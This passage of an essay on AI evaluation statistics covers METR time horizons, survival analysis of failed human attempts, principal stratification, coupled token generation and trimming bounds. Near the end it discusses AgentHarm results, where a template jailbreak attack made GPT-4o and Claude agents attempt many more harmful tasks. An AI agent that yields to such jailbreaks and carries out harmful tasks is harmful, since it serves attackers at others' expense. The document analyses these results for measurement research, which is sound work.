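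The researchers suggest multiplying accuracy by efficiency. With equal weights, and efficiency measured only on successful runs, Claude scores 0.54 (0.577 × 0.935), GPT-4.1 scores 0.49 and Mistral scores zero. If accuracy were the share of questions answered correctly, the product would be the average efficiency over all runs, with failed runs counted as zero. An agent can't raise it by skipping hard questions. But the product treats a 10% loss of accuracy as being as bad as a 10% loss of efficiency, and most users would probably prefer a correct answer that took an extra step to a wrong one.

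The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses efficiency as its main score. It gives players unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and measures how many moves they need to solve each one. To beat the benchmark, an AI system has to match human efficiency on average across all the private games, so efficiency on a few easy ones isn't enough. The score counts only moves in the game, so a system that thinks for an hour before each move can still look efficient.

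### How METR measures the length of a task

Selection can also affect the human times that evaluators use as a yardstick. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For each model, METR fits a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1/2. If every task's length doubled, every model's horizon would double too, although no model had changed.

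METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. (The geometric mean of 30 and 120 minutes is 60 minutes, because 30 × 120 = 60 × 60.) Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes on the two sets of longer tasks, but they give the number of attempts as 558 in one place and 454 in another, so the success rate was either 51% or 63%. The lengths therefore leave out between a third and a half of the attempts.

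METR left out failed attempts for two reasons. Including them would have required many more attempts, to estimate how the chance of success rises with time on each task. METR also wanted to exclude failures unrelated to how hard the task would be for a model. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme encouraged such failures, since a contractor could often earn more by guessing quickly or quitting and moving on to another task.

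The second reason is a good one if the aim is to measure how long a qualified person takes. A web designer's failure to write code for a graphics chip is little evidence of how long a specialist would need. But the filter also removes qualified people who were slow and gave up. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the measured task lengths too short, so the models look less capable than they are. They expect the bias to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half the people succeeded.

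METR also calculated a time horizon for the human contractors, using the same method as for models, so that failures counted against them. The humans' horizon was about 1.5 hours, although one might expect about eight, since METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

METR considers the 1.5-hour figure artificially low because so many failures seemed to result from the pay scheme, so it isn't evidence that models were about to overtake software engineers. The gap between 1.5 and eight hours still shows how much the treatment of failed attempts can change the result.

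### Counting the people who gave up

If someone gives up on a task after three hours, their completion time is censored, meaning we know only that they would have needed more than three hours. The same applies to an agent stopped at a time limit. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with censored times. Thomas Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that treating failed attempts as censored would increase the measured task lengths.

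Suppose five people attempt a task:

| Hours worked | What happened | People working until then | Estimated share needing longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana finishes | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 2 | Ben gives up | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | Cleo finishes | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 4 | Dan gives up | 2 | 53% |
| 6 | Eve finishes | 1 | 0% |

The last column uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard in medicine, to estimate the share of people who have not yet finished. Each time someone finishes, the analyst multiplies the previous share by the fraction of people still working who did not finish then. People who give up count as still working until they leave. The share first falls below half at six hours, which is the estimated median. The three successes alone have a median of three hours and a geometric mean of about 2.6 hours.

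A simpler method assumes that the chance of finishing in the next hour is always the same. The average time needed is then the total hours worked divided by the number of successes, or 16/3 ≈ 5.3 hours. Cost per success is calculated the same way.

Both methods assume that the people who leave would have done about as well as those who stay. This is reasonable if Ben left to collect his children from school, but not if he left because he was stuck.

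Suppose the five people would need 1, 3, 6, 10 and 10 hours, so the true median is six hours. Ben and Dan, who would need ten hours each, see this at once and quit after 30 minutes. Because they leave before anyone has finished, the Kaplan–Meier median is three hours, the same as if the evaluator had dropped them. The simpler method gives 11/3, or about 3.7 hours. These methods make a task look easier the sooner people recognise that it is too hard for them and quit.

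METR's contractors probably quit for some reasons unrelated to ability and others related to how slowly they were working. A bored contractor may have been as capable as the others, but METR also paid bonuses for finishing faster than other people, which gave anyone falling behind a reason to quit. METR could learn more by paying a fixed hourly rate and asking people who quit why they stopped and how much longer they think they would need.

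If failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones on average, the simpler method would raise the average task length by a factor of roughly 1.6 (454/286) or 2.0 (558/286). If failed attempts were shorter, the factor would be smaller, and it might be too small if people quit because they were stuck.

### Effects on the level and the trend

A factor of two is large for anyone who wants to know whether a particular model can do a four-hour task, but other uncertainties are just as large. According to Kwa's note, the error bars on a model's horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

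Other biases have the opposite effect. METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still uses only successful times, but METR says the task lengths are probably too long for an expert doing similar work in their normal job, because the contractors start with little background. In METR's test on its own software, one repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

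Random variation in how long people take also affects measured time horizons. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest measured times therefore probably include some where people happened to be slow, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Barry roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% cut is possible.

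Counting only successful attempts could offset some or all of that. Barry says that accounting for failed human attempts would be a reasonable change, but he didn't make it, so the direction of the combined error is unknown. His estimate of the variation also comes from successful attempts, so it may be too low if the slowest people tended to quit.

This bias affects the long-run trend in time horizons much less than their level. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every 212 days since 2019. If every task really took twice as long as estimated, every horizon would double, but the doubling time wouldn't change. The projected date for a model with a one-month horizon would be one doubling time earlier, or about seven months.

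The filter probably affects long tasks more than short ones, which changes the slope slightly. METR's longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of 13.3 doublings. Suppose the shortest lengths are correct, the longest should be doubled, and the error grows steadily in between. The range would then span 14.3 doublings, and the doubling time would fall from 212 days to about 197, which is within METR's 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

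The same error matters more over a short period. Kwa wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the article, doubling every 3.5 months. If the task lengths used were half their true values at the upper end of that range and correct at the lower end, the real growth would be twelvefold, with a doubling every 2.5 months. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so a systematic error there could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

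Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. For 29% of the tasks, human times were missing or unreliable, for example because too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. This limits the bias from timing only successful attempts on the hardest tasks, but introduces any errors in the experts' estimates.

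The two statisticians don't dispute the exponential growth, but they find that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

They also estimated an ability score for each model. After they rescaled these scores to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, the two sets of figures were almost identical. This suggests that the steady rise isn't just a result of converting ability into human hours, but the support is only partial because their statistical model also uses the human times. They also assume that METR measured those times well, so their analysis doesn't test the success filter.

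This evidence makes it unlikely that the filter created the long-run trend or hid a very different one. The filter is a more serious problem for claims about one model's horizon or a single year's acceleration. METR also warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Whether agents fail less as a task goes on

Some researchers have used the same success curves to study how an agent's *hazard* changes during a task. The hazard is the chance that a run that hasn't failed yet will fail in the next moment. In 2025 Toby Ord observed that a constant hazard fitted METR's data well. Later analyses seemed to show that the hazard falls as the task goes on, and Ord revised his view.

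Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can't establish this, because selection among tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks, whatever their length, are ones the agent never fails, and on the other half it has a 50% chance of failing in each hour:

| Task length | Success rate | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75% | 25% |
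| 2 hours | 62.5% | 17% |
| 3 hours | 56.25% | 10% |

The apparent failure rate falls from 25% to 10%, although the risk stays constant within each task, because safe tasks make up a larger share of the runs still going after the first hour.

Running an agent several times on each task helps distinguish the two explanations. In this example, the agent succeeds in 62.5% of two-hour runs. If every two-hour task had that same success rate, two runs on the same task would both succeed 39% of the time (0.625²). The actual figure is 53%, because the agent always succeeds on half the tasks.

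Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found no good evidence of a falling hazard. In the newer of METR's two public datasets, the hazard seemed to rise during a task for nine of the ten strongest models. But this result depends heavily on which human times the analyst uses. When Zhao kept only tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten.

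It also assumes that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by giving the model Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

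A long task can be harder from the start, and evaluators usually can't distinguish this from a risk of failure that builds up along the way if they only have final success rates. Zhao recommends using tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps, and recording at fixed checkpoints whether each run is still correct.

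## Comparing models on the items both would complete

Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to beat an older tool by 10.8 points at guessing voters' race, but it was 0.7 points behind on the voters both had labelled. Comparing models on shared items shows which gives better results when both produce one. Medical statisticians worked out the theory for this kind of comparison, and their version of the problem is harder because a patient can't go through the same trial both with and without the drug.

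*Principal stratification* groups patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, instead of by what did happen under the one they took. *Conditional separable effects* (Stensrud, Robins and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to James Robins, who introduced it with some scepticism in 1986, and credits the name to Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin, who strongly advocated the method in 2002.

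### A good drug that looks harmful

Rubin invents a population of patients and gives their average quality of life two years later, if they are alive to have one:

| Share of patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Live, 900 | Live, 700 |
| 40% | Live, 600 | Die |
| 20% | Die | Live, 800 |
| 20% | Die | Die |

The drug raises survival from 40% to 60%. It also raises quality of life by 200 points for the patients in the first row, the only ones who have a quality of life either way. But a researcher who compares survivors finds

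with the drug: (20 × 900 + 40 × 600) / 60 = 700

without the drug: (20 × 700 + 20 × 800) / 40 = 750

and concludes that the drug makes life 50 points worse. The drug's average is low because two-thirds of its survivors are very ill people whom it kept alive.

The 200 is the survivor average causal effect. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework*, write it as

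SACE = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = 1, S(0) = 1]

where E means "the average of" and the vertical bar means "among those with". In an AI evaluation, this is the average change in quality on the always-completed items.

Conditioning on survival caused the bias earlier, but this formula conditions on survival under both treatments. The drug can't change whether a patient would survive under both. A patient who would is in the first row whichever treatment they take, so that row is a legitimate subgroup, like women or people over 60. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) gives this as the reason that an effect within a stratum has a causal interpretation.

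### What a trial can't show

A patient who takes the drug and survives might have lived or died without it. Nobody finds out which, so the treated survivors are an unknown mixture of the first two rows, and the untreated survivors are a mixture of the first and third.

A larger trial would measure the survival rate under each treatment more precisely, but it wouldn't show how many patients would survive under both. Rubin notes that researchers can't estimate from the data how a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related. If 60% survive with the drug and 40% without it, the patients who would survive either way could make up 40% of the population, if the drug never kills anyone, or none of it, if the drug saves 60% and kills the other 40%.

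Researchers fill the gap with assumptions such as *monotonicity*, which would rule out the third row, the patients whom the drug kills. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes this assumption about telecare for older people, which is unlikely to shorten anyone's life. Under this assumption, everyone who survives without the treatment would also survive with it, and everyone who dies despite the treatment would have died anyway. The treated survivors are still a mixture, but the researcher now knows its proportions.

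*Principal ignorability* deals with that mixture. *Multiply robust estimation of causal effects under principal ignorability* (2020) states it as an equation, which for treated survivors reads

E[Y(1) | would live either way, X] = E[Y(1) | saved by the drug, X]

X stands for features measured before treatment, such as age or severity. Among treated patients with the same X, those whom the drug saved do as well on average as those who never needed it. *Principal Score Methods* (2016) compares this to the assumption behind many observational studies that people with the same recorded features are comparable whichever treatment they took.

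Both assumptions are false in Rubin's example. A researcher who made them without measuring any features would get 700 − 750 = −50, the same answer as comparing only the survivors.

Measurements taken before treatment can help identify the patients who would survive in either arm. Rubin adds each patient's quality of life before the trial, which is around 800 in the first row of the table, 500 in the second, 900 in the third and 300 in the fourth. The researcher then sees that patients who started near 800 survive in both arms, and can directly compare their 900 in one arm with their 700 in the other. Real measurements rarely separate the groups this clearly. Rubin also warns that measurements taken after treatment don't help in the same way, since the drug may have changed them.

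### The same assumptions with split traffic

AI companies face the problem as it arises in medicine when they send each user's request to only one of two models. In the earlier 100-item example, the old model completes every item, with quality 0.9 on easy items and 0.5 on hard ones, while the new model declines 40 of the 50 hard items.

Suppose now that each model receives its own large batch of requests with this mix, so the company never sees both models' answers to a request. Under monotonicity, whatever the new model completes, the old one would have completed too. An easy request is therefore certain to be always-completed and a hard one has a 20% chance. Statisticians call such a chance a *principal score*. The company uses it to reweight the old model's results, which gives every 50 easy requests a partner group of ten hard ones:

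old model, reweighted: (50 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5) / 60 = 0.833

The new model's answers still average 0.733, so the estimated effect is −0.10, which is correct. Reweighting also determines how much each level of difficulty should count, which splitting the results by difficulty did not.

The estimate depends on the old model doing equally well on the hard requests that the new model would answer and those it would decline. If the new model answers the easiest of the hard requests, and the old model averages 0.7 on those, the old model's true average on the always-completed requests is 0.867 and the real effect is −0.133. The company couldn't tell from its own data whether this was the case.

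*Partial identification of principal causal effects under violations of principal ignorability* (2024) notes that estimating the principal scores takes a further assumption beyond principal ignorability. The analysis here assumed monotonicity. If the new model also answers some requests that the old one would have declined, that assumption fails and the weights are wrong.

In medicine, a cross-over trial comes close to observing both outcomes, because each patient takes both treatments, one after the other. *Outcomes truncated by death in RCTs* (2023) describes researchers who used such a trial to check the usual assumptions. Monotonicity held poorly for two of the variables they used to define strata, but a form of principal ignorability seemed reasonable. The design works only if the first treatment has no lasting effect and the timing doesn't matter, and it can't show who would die under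 both treatments.

### Running both models on the same item

An AI evaluator can give two models the same item under the same conditions, which a cross-over trial only approximates. A model that starts a fresh session has no memory of the test, and one model's attempt doesn't change the item for the other.

If each model always gives the same output to the same input, the evaluator can run both on every item and list the ones that both completed. The SACE is the average difference in quality over that list. The evaluator doesn't need to assume monotonicity, because they can check whether there are any items that only the new model completed. They don't need to assume principal ignorability either, because they already know which items both models completed.

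The shared-item comparison is one of the easiest corrections to make, because an evaluator who has kept item-by-item results for both models can calculate it without running anything again.

### When a model completes an item only sometimes

Most language models don't give the same output every time, because software draws each token at random from probabilities the model calculates. A model may therefore answer a request once and refuse it the next time.

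Suppose that model A completes an item 60% of the time and model B completes it 50% of the time. If their runs are independent, the chance that both complete it is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If the runs are dependent, the chance can be higher or lower. For example, suppose a computer draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and A completes the item if the number is below 0.6. If B completes it when the same number is below 0.5, B completes it only when A does, so the chance that both do is 0.5. If B instead completes it when the number is above 0.5, its completion rate is still 50%, but both complete it only when the number is between 0.5 and 0.6, so the chance is 0.1.

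| How the runs are linked | Both complete | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Same number, same direction | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Same number, opposite direction | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

A has the same completion rate in every row, and so does B. Running each model separately a million times would establish the 60% and the 50% very precisely but give no reason to prefer one row over another. So "the items both would complete" has no definite meaning until the evaluator decides how to link the runs.

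This choice can change the sign of the result. Suppose a test has two items. Both models always complete the first, and the new model's answer is 0.1 worse. The old model completes the second 60% of the time and the new one 50% of the time, and the new model's answer is 0.3 better whenever it gives one. If *p* is the chance that both complete the second item, then

SACE = (−0.1 + 0.3*p*) / (1 + *p*)

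This is −0.064 when *p* is 0.1, −0.008 when it is 0.3, and +0.033 when it is 0.5.

### Giving both models the same luck

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, link the runs on purpose. Their sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = the *t* with the largest log(probability of *t*) + noise(*t*)

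In *coupled* generation, both models get the same noise at each step, in practice by starting with the same random seed. Two identical models then write identical replies. If they ran independently, they would disagree on some questions by chance, and the evaluator would need many runs to find that they were equally good.

Coupling doesn't change the expected difference between two models' average scores, because it changes only which outputs appear together. But it reduces the noise in that difference if the models tend to succeed and fail together. On college computer science questions, coupling two small Llama models gave the same precision with 40% fewer samples. With more similar models, the reduction reached 75%.

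Win rates are different. A win rate is the share of prompts on which one model's reply beats another's, so it depends on which replies appear together. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, each with a good reply and a bad one:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the good reply, first prompt | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Chance of the good reply, second prompt | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
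| Average win rate, independent runs | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.162 |
| Average win rate, coupled runs | 0.053 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

Model 1 comes last with independent runs and first with coupled ones. The researchers also found a milder change in ranking when they ran six Llama models on 500 chatbot questions, ten times each, with GPT-4o as the judge. An 8-billion-parameter model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself when the runs were independent, but came first alone when they were coupled.

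The experiments concern accuracy and preferences, but refusals raise the same issue. The SACE resembles a win rate because it depends on what both models do in the same attempt. The paper's analysis implies that coupling makes the overlap as large as possible when the models can only reply with one of two tokens, such as "yes" or "no". If one token meant answering and the other meant refusing, the overlap in the example above would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. Longer replies give the two models more chances to diverge, so the overlap would probably be smaller.

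Coupling requires access to each model's token probabilities, which outsiders often lack, and the two models must share a token vocabulary. It makes little difference when the models are very unlike each other, because the same noise then leads them to unrelated replies. It is best suited to a developer comparing a model before and after a round of training.

### Averaging several runs on each item

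An evaluator can avoid linking the runs by comparing averages within each item. They run each model, say, ten times on every item and record two things for each model: how often it completed the item, *p*, and the average quality of its completed runs, *q*. The overall effect is a weighted average of the differences:

effect = Σ *w* × (*q*(1) − *q*(0)) / Σ *w*

where Σ means "add up over all items" and *w* is the weight of each item. If *w* is *p*(0) × *p*(1), the result is the SACE for independent runs, which was −0.008 in the two-item example. If every item that both models can complete gets the same weight, the result is (−0.1 + 0.3)/2, or +0.10. The product suits an evaluator who cares about attempts, since it gives less weight to items that one of the models usually declines. Equal weights suit one who cares about the items themselves. Either is defensible if the evaluator chooses it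 before seeing the results.

Weighting items equally is less reliable when completion is rare. A model that completes an item 10% of the time has a 35% chance of not completing it in any of ten runs (0.9¹⁰), so the item may drop out of the comparison by chance. If it stays in, its quality score may come from a single run. Evaluators should therefore set the number of runs and the minimum number of completions in advance.

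Averaging a model's completed runs on each item also leaves some selection bias within the item. Suppose a coding agent finishes only three of its ten runs on a task, the three in which it happened to open the right file first. Its average quality covers only those lucky runs, while a second agent that finishes all ten has its unlucky runs counted too and may look worse even if it is better. The bias is likely to be small for a chatbot that refuses roughly at random, and larger for agents, whose early steps affect both whether they finish and how well.

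### How much the shared items leave out

Even an accurate SACE may apply to very few items. Stensrud and colleagues warn that the stratum may be a highly unusual part of the population or may not exist. In a vaccine trial, for example, the effect on the amount of virus in the blood applies to people who would catch the infection with or without the vaccine, and there are few of them if the vaccine works well.

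Safety evaluations can have the same problem. Without an attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted only 39 of AgentHarm's 264 public tasks, so there are at most 39 tasks it would attempt both with and without the attack. The attack is dangerous because it made the agent attempt at least 181 others, all of which the SACE excludes. An evaluator who publishes the SACE needs to publish the change in completion rate alongside it.

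Statisticians disagree about how serious this is. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, say that the SACE has had limited use in practice, partly because it describes an unobserved and often healthier group, whereas doctors and policymakers have to decide for everyone. In a panel discussion published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected to the vaccine example, saying, "You have no idea who those individuals are." Devan Mehrotra replied that his team, which had thought its HIV vaccine fairly unlikely to prevent infection, had made such an effect the main analysis of the vaccine's trial.

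Mehrotra's defence works well for his case. If a vaccine prevents few infections, nearly everyone who catches the virus with it would have caught it without it, so the stratum leaves out very few infected people. But a simple comparison of infected people is also least biased then. When a vaccine prevents more infections, the SACE corrects more bias but covers a smaller share of infected people.

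### Rankings that go in circles

The shared items change with each pair of models, which can make a ranking impossible. Here three models each decline one kind of question:

| Questions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.6 | declines | 0.8 |
| Medicine | 0.8 | 0.6 | declines |
| Programming | declines | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Model A beats model B on medicine, the only subject they share. B beats C on programming, and C beats A on law. Each comparison is correct, but the three results form a cycle, so they can't be used to decide which model is best overall.

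Zhao and colleagues mention a related problem in long trials. Some researchers calculate the SACE at each of several visits, but fewer patients would survive to the later visits under either treatment. The SACE may therefore change between visits because it covers a different group of patients, even if nobody's response to the drug has changed.

A leaderboard could use only the items that every model completed, which would give a consistent order, but the table has no such items. If 20 models each completed 95% of a test and their gaps were unrelated, only 36% of the items would be common to all of them (0.95²⁰). Each new model would shrink the list further and could reverse the order of two older ones. The SACE is much better suited to comparing a model with its predecessor than to ranking all the models on the market.

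### Whether the stratum is real

Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, doubt that principal strata usually exist. In their view, a stratum makes sense only if something measurable before treatment fully determines how the person would respond to each option. An economist's perfectly rational agent might meet that condition, but real people often don't do what they said they would, so it may not make sense to ask which stratum they belong to.

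A language model meets the condition better than any patient does. Fixing the weights, prompt, software and random seed determines the output and whether the model completes the item. With coupled runs, the evaluator can look up the stratum of each combination of item and seed. But the stratum depends on the sampler as well as the models. A different sampler could assign attempts to different strata without changing either model's completion rate, and no user would notice. The seed also doesn't control events outside the model, such as a change to a live website that an agent is using.

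Dawid and Didelez also object on practical grounds that a doctor can't tell whether a patient would survive under either treatment, so an effect on such patients is typically no help in choosing a treatment. An AI customer could find out whether two models would both complete a request by running both, but would then have both answers and could use the better one.

Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, objects to researchers studying a stratum only because their method offers nothing else, though he does not object to the strata themselves. He argues that "frameworks should serve, not alter research questions." One of his examples is the direct effect of a grandfather's income on a child's education, apart from its effect through the father. Principal stratification defines this effect only for families where the income made no difference to the father's education, but most people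 who ask about it are also interested in other families.

Pearl accepts that patients who would survive whichever treatment they received may be the ones a study is about. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal Stratification -- a Goal or a Tool?" by Judea Pearl*, also defend some of the vaccine effects as "of genuine scientific interest", but concede that another popular use of the strata is not of ultimate interest.

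Pearl's test is easy to apply to AI. If a developer suspects that safety training has made a model's ordinary answers vaguer, the SACE is the right measure because the developer's question is about the items that both versions answer. A customer deciding whether to switch also cares about declined requests, so using the SACE would change the question.

### Splitting the change in two

Stensrud and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't require knowing what would happen to the same patient under two treatments. They imagine splitting the treatment into two parts, one that affects survival and one that affects only the outcome. A chemotherapy drug, for instance, may slow the cancer and also cause diarrhoea and mouth ulcers. A modified drug might keep the first property and lose the second. The *conditional separable effect* is the difference that the second part makes among patients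 who survive when everyone gets the same version of the first:

E[Y(*a*, *d*) − Y(*b*, *d*) | survives under *d*]

Here *a* and *b* are the two versions of the part that affects only the outcome, and *d* is a fixed version of the part that affects survival. Because *d* alone determines who survives, researchers could observe the relevant patients directly in a trial of the modified drugs. They could also test the validity of the split by checking whether survival is the same under *a* and *b*. No experiment can similarly test the assumptions that usually identify the SACE.

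For a drug, the modified version may exist only in theory. For an AI system with a separate filter, the evaluator can often build it. Suppose a company introduces new weights and a stricter filter at the same time. The old filter let all 100 items through and the new one blocks 40 hard items. The new weights are 0.05 worse on easy items and 0.15 worse on hard ones. The evaluator runs both sets of weights behind each filter:

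| Filter | Items that get through | Effect of the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 easy, 50 hard | −0.10 |
| New | 50 easy, 10 hard | −0.067 |

The effect of the weights depends on which filter stays fixed. With the new filter fixed, it equals the SACE for the whole change, because the 60 items that pass that filter are the ones both full systems answer. Stensrud and colleagues prove that the two measures agree when monotonicity holds and each part of the treatment affects only what it should.

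The split fails if the new weights also refuse some of the requests that the filter lets through, because the weights then affect completion as well as quality. The evaluator would notice this as a difference in completion rates between the old and new weights behind the same filter. A single round of safety training that changes both refusals and writing style is even harder to split. A developer could try training one version on the refusal examples and another on the rest, but the two kinds of training might affect each other.

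Stensrud and colleagues argue that if nobody can describe a plausible way to separate the two parts, the relevance of any effect on the outcome apart from survival is unclear, including the SACE. This view seems too strict for AI evaluations in which both models have answered the same items. A developer can learn that the shared answers got worse, and read them to see how, without knowing which part of the training was responsible.

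### Agents that stop at different points

The SACE treats completion as all or nothing, which wastes information when agents stop partway through. A method Zhao and colleagues propose for patients could be adapted to agents. It divides each patient's time into the period when the patient would be alive under both treatments and the extra period that only one treatment would provide. It compares outcomes over the first period and describes the second separately. Every patient contributes, including those who would die early under both treatments.

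Suppose the old agent stops after 20 steps on a task and the new one after 50. An evaluator could compare the harm each did in its first 20 steps, then report what the new agent did in the other 30. Adding up harm or cost over the shared steps would give long runs more influence, while averaging would weight every task equally. The evaluator can run both agents on the same task, whereas Zhao and colleagues need further assumptions to work out how long a patient would have lived on the other treatment.

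They also note that comparing patients at the end of the shared period favours the treatment that prolongs life, because one patient is close to death by then and the other isn't. Likewise, an agent that gives up at step 20 may have been stuck since step 12, while the other agent is halfway through a sensible plan. Steps also have to represent roughly the same amount of work for both agents. An agent that writes a whole program in a single step will have done much more by step 20 than one that writes it line by line.

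## Bounding the effect when the shared items are unknown

Without item-by-item results for both models, a single estimate of the SACE (the average effect on the always-completed items) requires an assumption such as principal ignorability. Someone who doubts that assumption can calculate a range instead.

*Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification When Some Outcomes are Truncated* (Zhang and Rubin, 2003) derives such ranges for experiments where death or dropout leaves no outcome to measure. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) develops a version for wages, which exist only for people with jobs. Statisticians call these ranges *trimming bounds*.

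### Trimming step by step

In the 100-item example, the old model completes every item and scores 0.9 on 50 and 0.5 on the other 50. The new model completes 60% of the items and averages 0.733 on those. Suppose each model receives its own large batch of requests, and the analyst has no record of which requests were hard.

1. Find the always-completed share. Under monotonicity, the old model would have completed everything the new one completes. The always-completed items therefore make up 60 of every 100 that the old model completes.
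2. Work out how good or bad those 60 could be. If they are the old model's best 60, they average (50 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5) / 60 = 0.833. If they are its worst 60, they average (10 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.5) / 60 = 0.567.
3. Subtract each figure from the new model's average. The effect lies between 0.733 − 0.833 = −0.10 and 0.733 − 0.567 = +0.167.

The name comes from the second step, where the analyst trims 40 scores from one end of the list or the other. The true effect is −0.10, at the lower end of the range, because the new model declined 40 of the items on which the old model scored lowest. The midpoint is +0.033, so an analyst who reported it as a best guess would get the sign wrong.

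Lee proves that these bounds are *sharp*, meaning that no narrower range follows from the same data and assumptions. Imai (2008) proves the same for Zhang and Rubin's bounds, with and without the monotonicity assumption, in *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"*.

The width of the bounds depends heavily on the gap between the two completion rates. Lee studied the Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people that offered places by random draw. Four years after the draw, 61% of the people offered a place had a wage, compared with 57% of the others, so Lee trimmed only 6.8% of the first group's wages and found an effect on wages of between about −2% and +9%. At week 90 the two employment rates were almost equal, so the range was 4.2% to 4.3%, even though about 54% of the wages were missing.

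### A version that needs only averages

Published evaluations rarely list every score. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, though, averages are enough for a wider set of bounds.

Suppose a jailbreak makes a model attempt more tasks. Let *q* be the share of the attacked model's attempts that it would also have made without the attack. Under monotonicity,

*q* = completion rate without the attack / completion rate with it

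The attacked model's average, *M*, mixes two groups. Let *A* be its average on the always-attempted tasks and *B* its average on the newly attempted ones. Then

*M* = *q* × *A* + (1 − *q*) × *B*

*A* = (*M* − (1 − *q*) × *B*) / *q*

Nobody knows *B*, but it can't be below 0 or above 1. Setting *B* to 1 gives the lowest possible *A*, and setting it to 0 gives the highest:

lowest *A* = (*M* − (1 − *q*)) / *q*, or 0 if that is negative

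highest *A* = *M* / *q*, or 1 if that is more than 1

Subtracting the model's average without the attack from both figures gives the bounds on the effect.

### The template attack on AgentHarm

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the same AgentHarm tasks with and without the template attack, but their tables give only averages for each condition. Non-refusal harm scores lie between 0 and 1, so the formulas apply.

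Without the attack, GPT-4o attempted 51.1% of the public tasks and averaged 90.1% on them. With it, GPT-4o attempted 86.4% and averaged 84.2%.

*q* = 0.511 / 0.864 = 0.591

lowest *A* = (0.842 − 0.409) / 0.591 = 0.733

highest *A* = 0.842 / 0.591 = 1.42, so 1

The effect is therefore between −16.8 points (73.3 − 90.1) and +9.9 points (100 − 90.1). The attack may have made GPT-4o worse or better at tasks it would have attempted anyway, or made no difference. The bounds rule out a collapse, because the attacked agent still earned at least 73% of the available credit on those tasks.

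For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public set, the completion rates were 14.8% and 83.3%, and the averages were 91.0% and 81.9%.

*q* = 0.148 / 0.833 = 0.178

lowest *A* = (0.819 − 0.822) / 0.178 = −0.02, so 0

highest *A* = 0.819 / 0.178 = 4.6, so 1

The attack's effect on this group could be anywhere from −91.0 to +9.0 points, which is the full range possible with an average of 91.0%. The published averages can't narrow that range because the newly attempted tasks outnumber the old ones by enough to account for all the harm the attacked agent did.

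On the private set, Claude's completion rates were 26.5% and 84.8%, and its averages were 37.4% and 80.7%.

*q* = 0.265 / 0.848 = 0.3125

lowest *A* = (0.807 − 0.6875) / 0.3125 = 0.382

highest *A* = 0.807 / 0.3125 = 2.6, so 1

If monotonicity holds, the attack raised Claude's score on the tasks it would have attempted anyway by between 0.8 and 62.6 points, so the effect could be trivial or very large.

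A weaker attack gives much tighter bounds because it changes completion less. Forced tool calls raised Claude's completion rate on the public set only from 14.8% to 19.7%, and by the same formulas their effect is between about −8 and +9 points.

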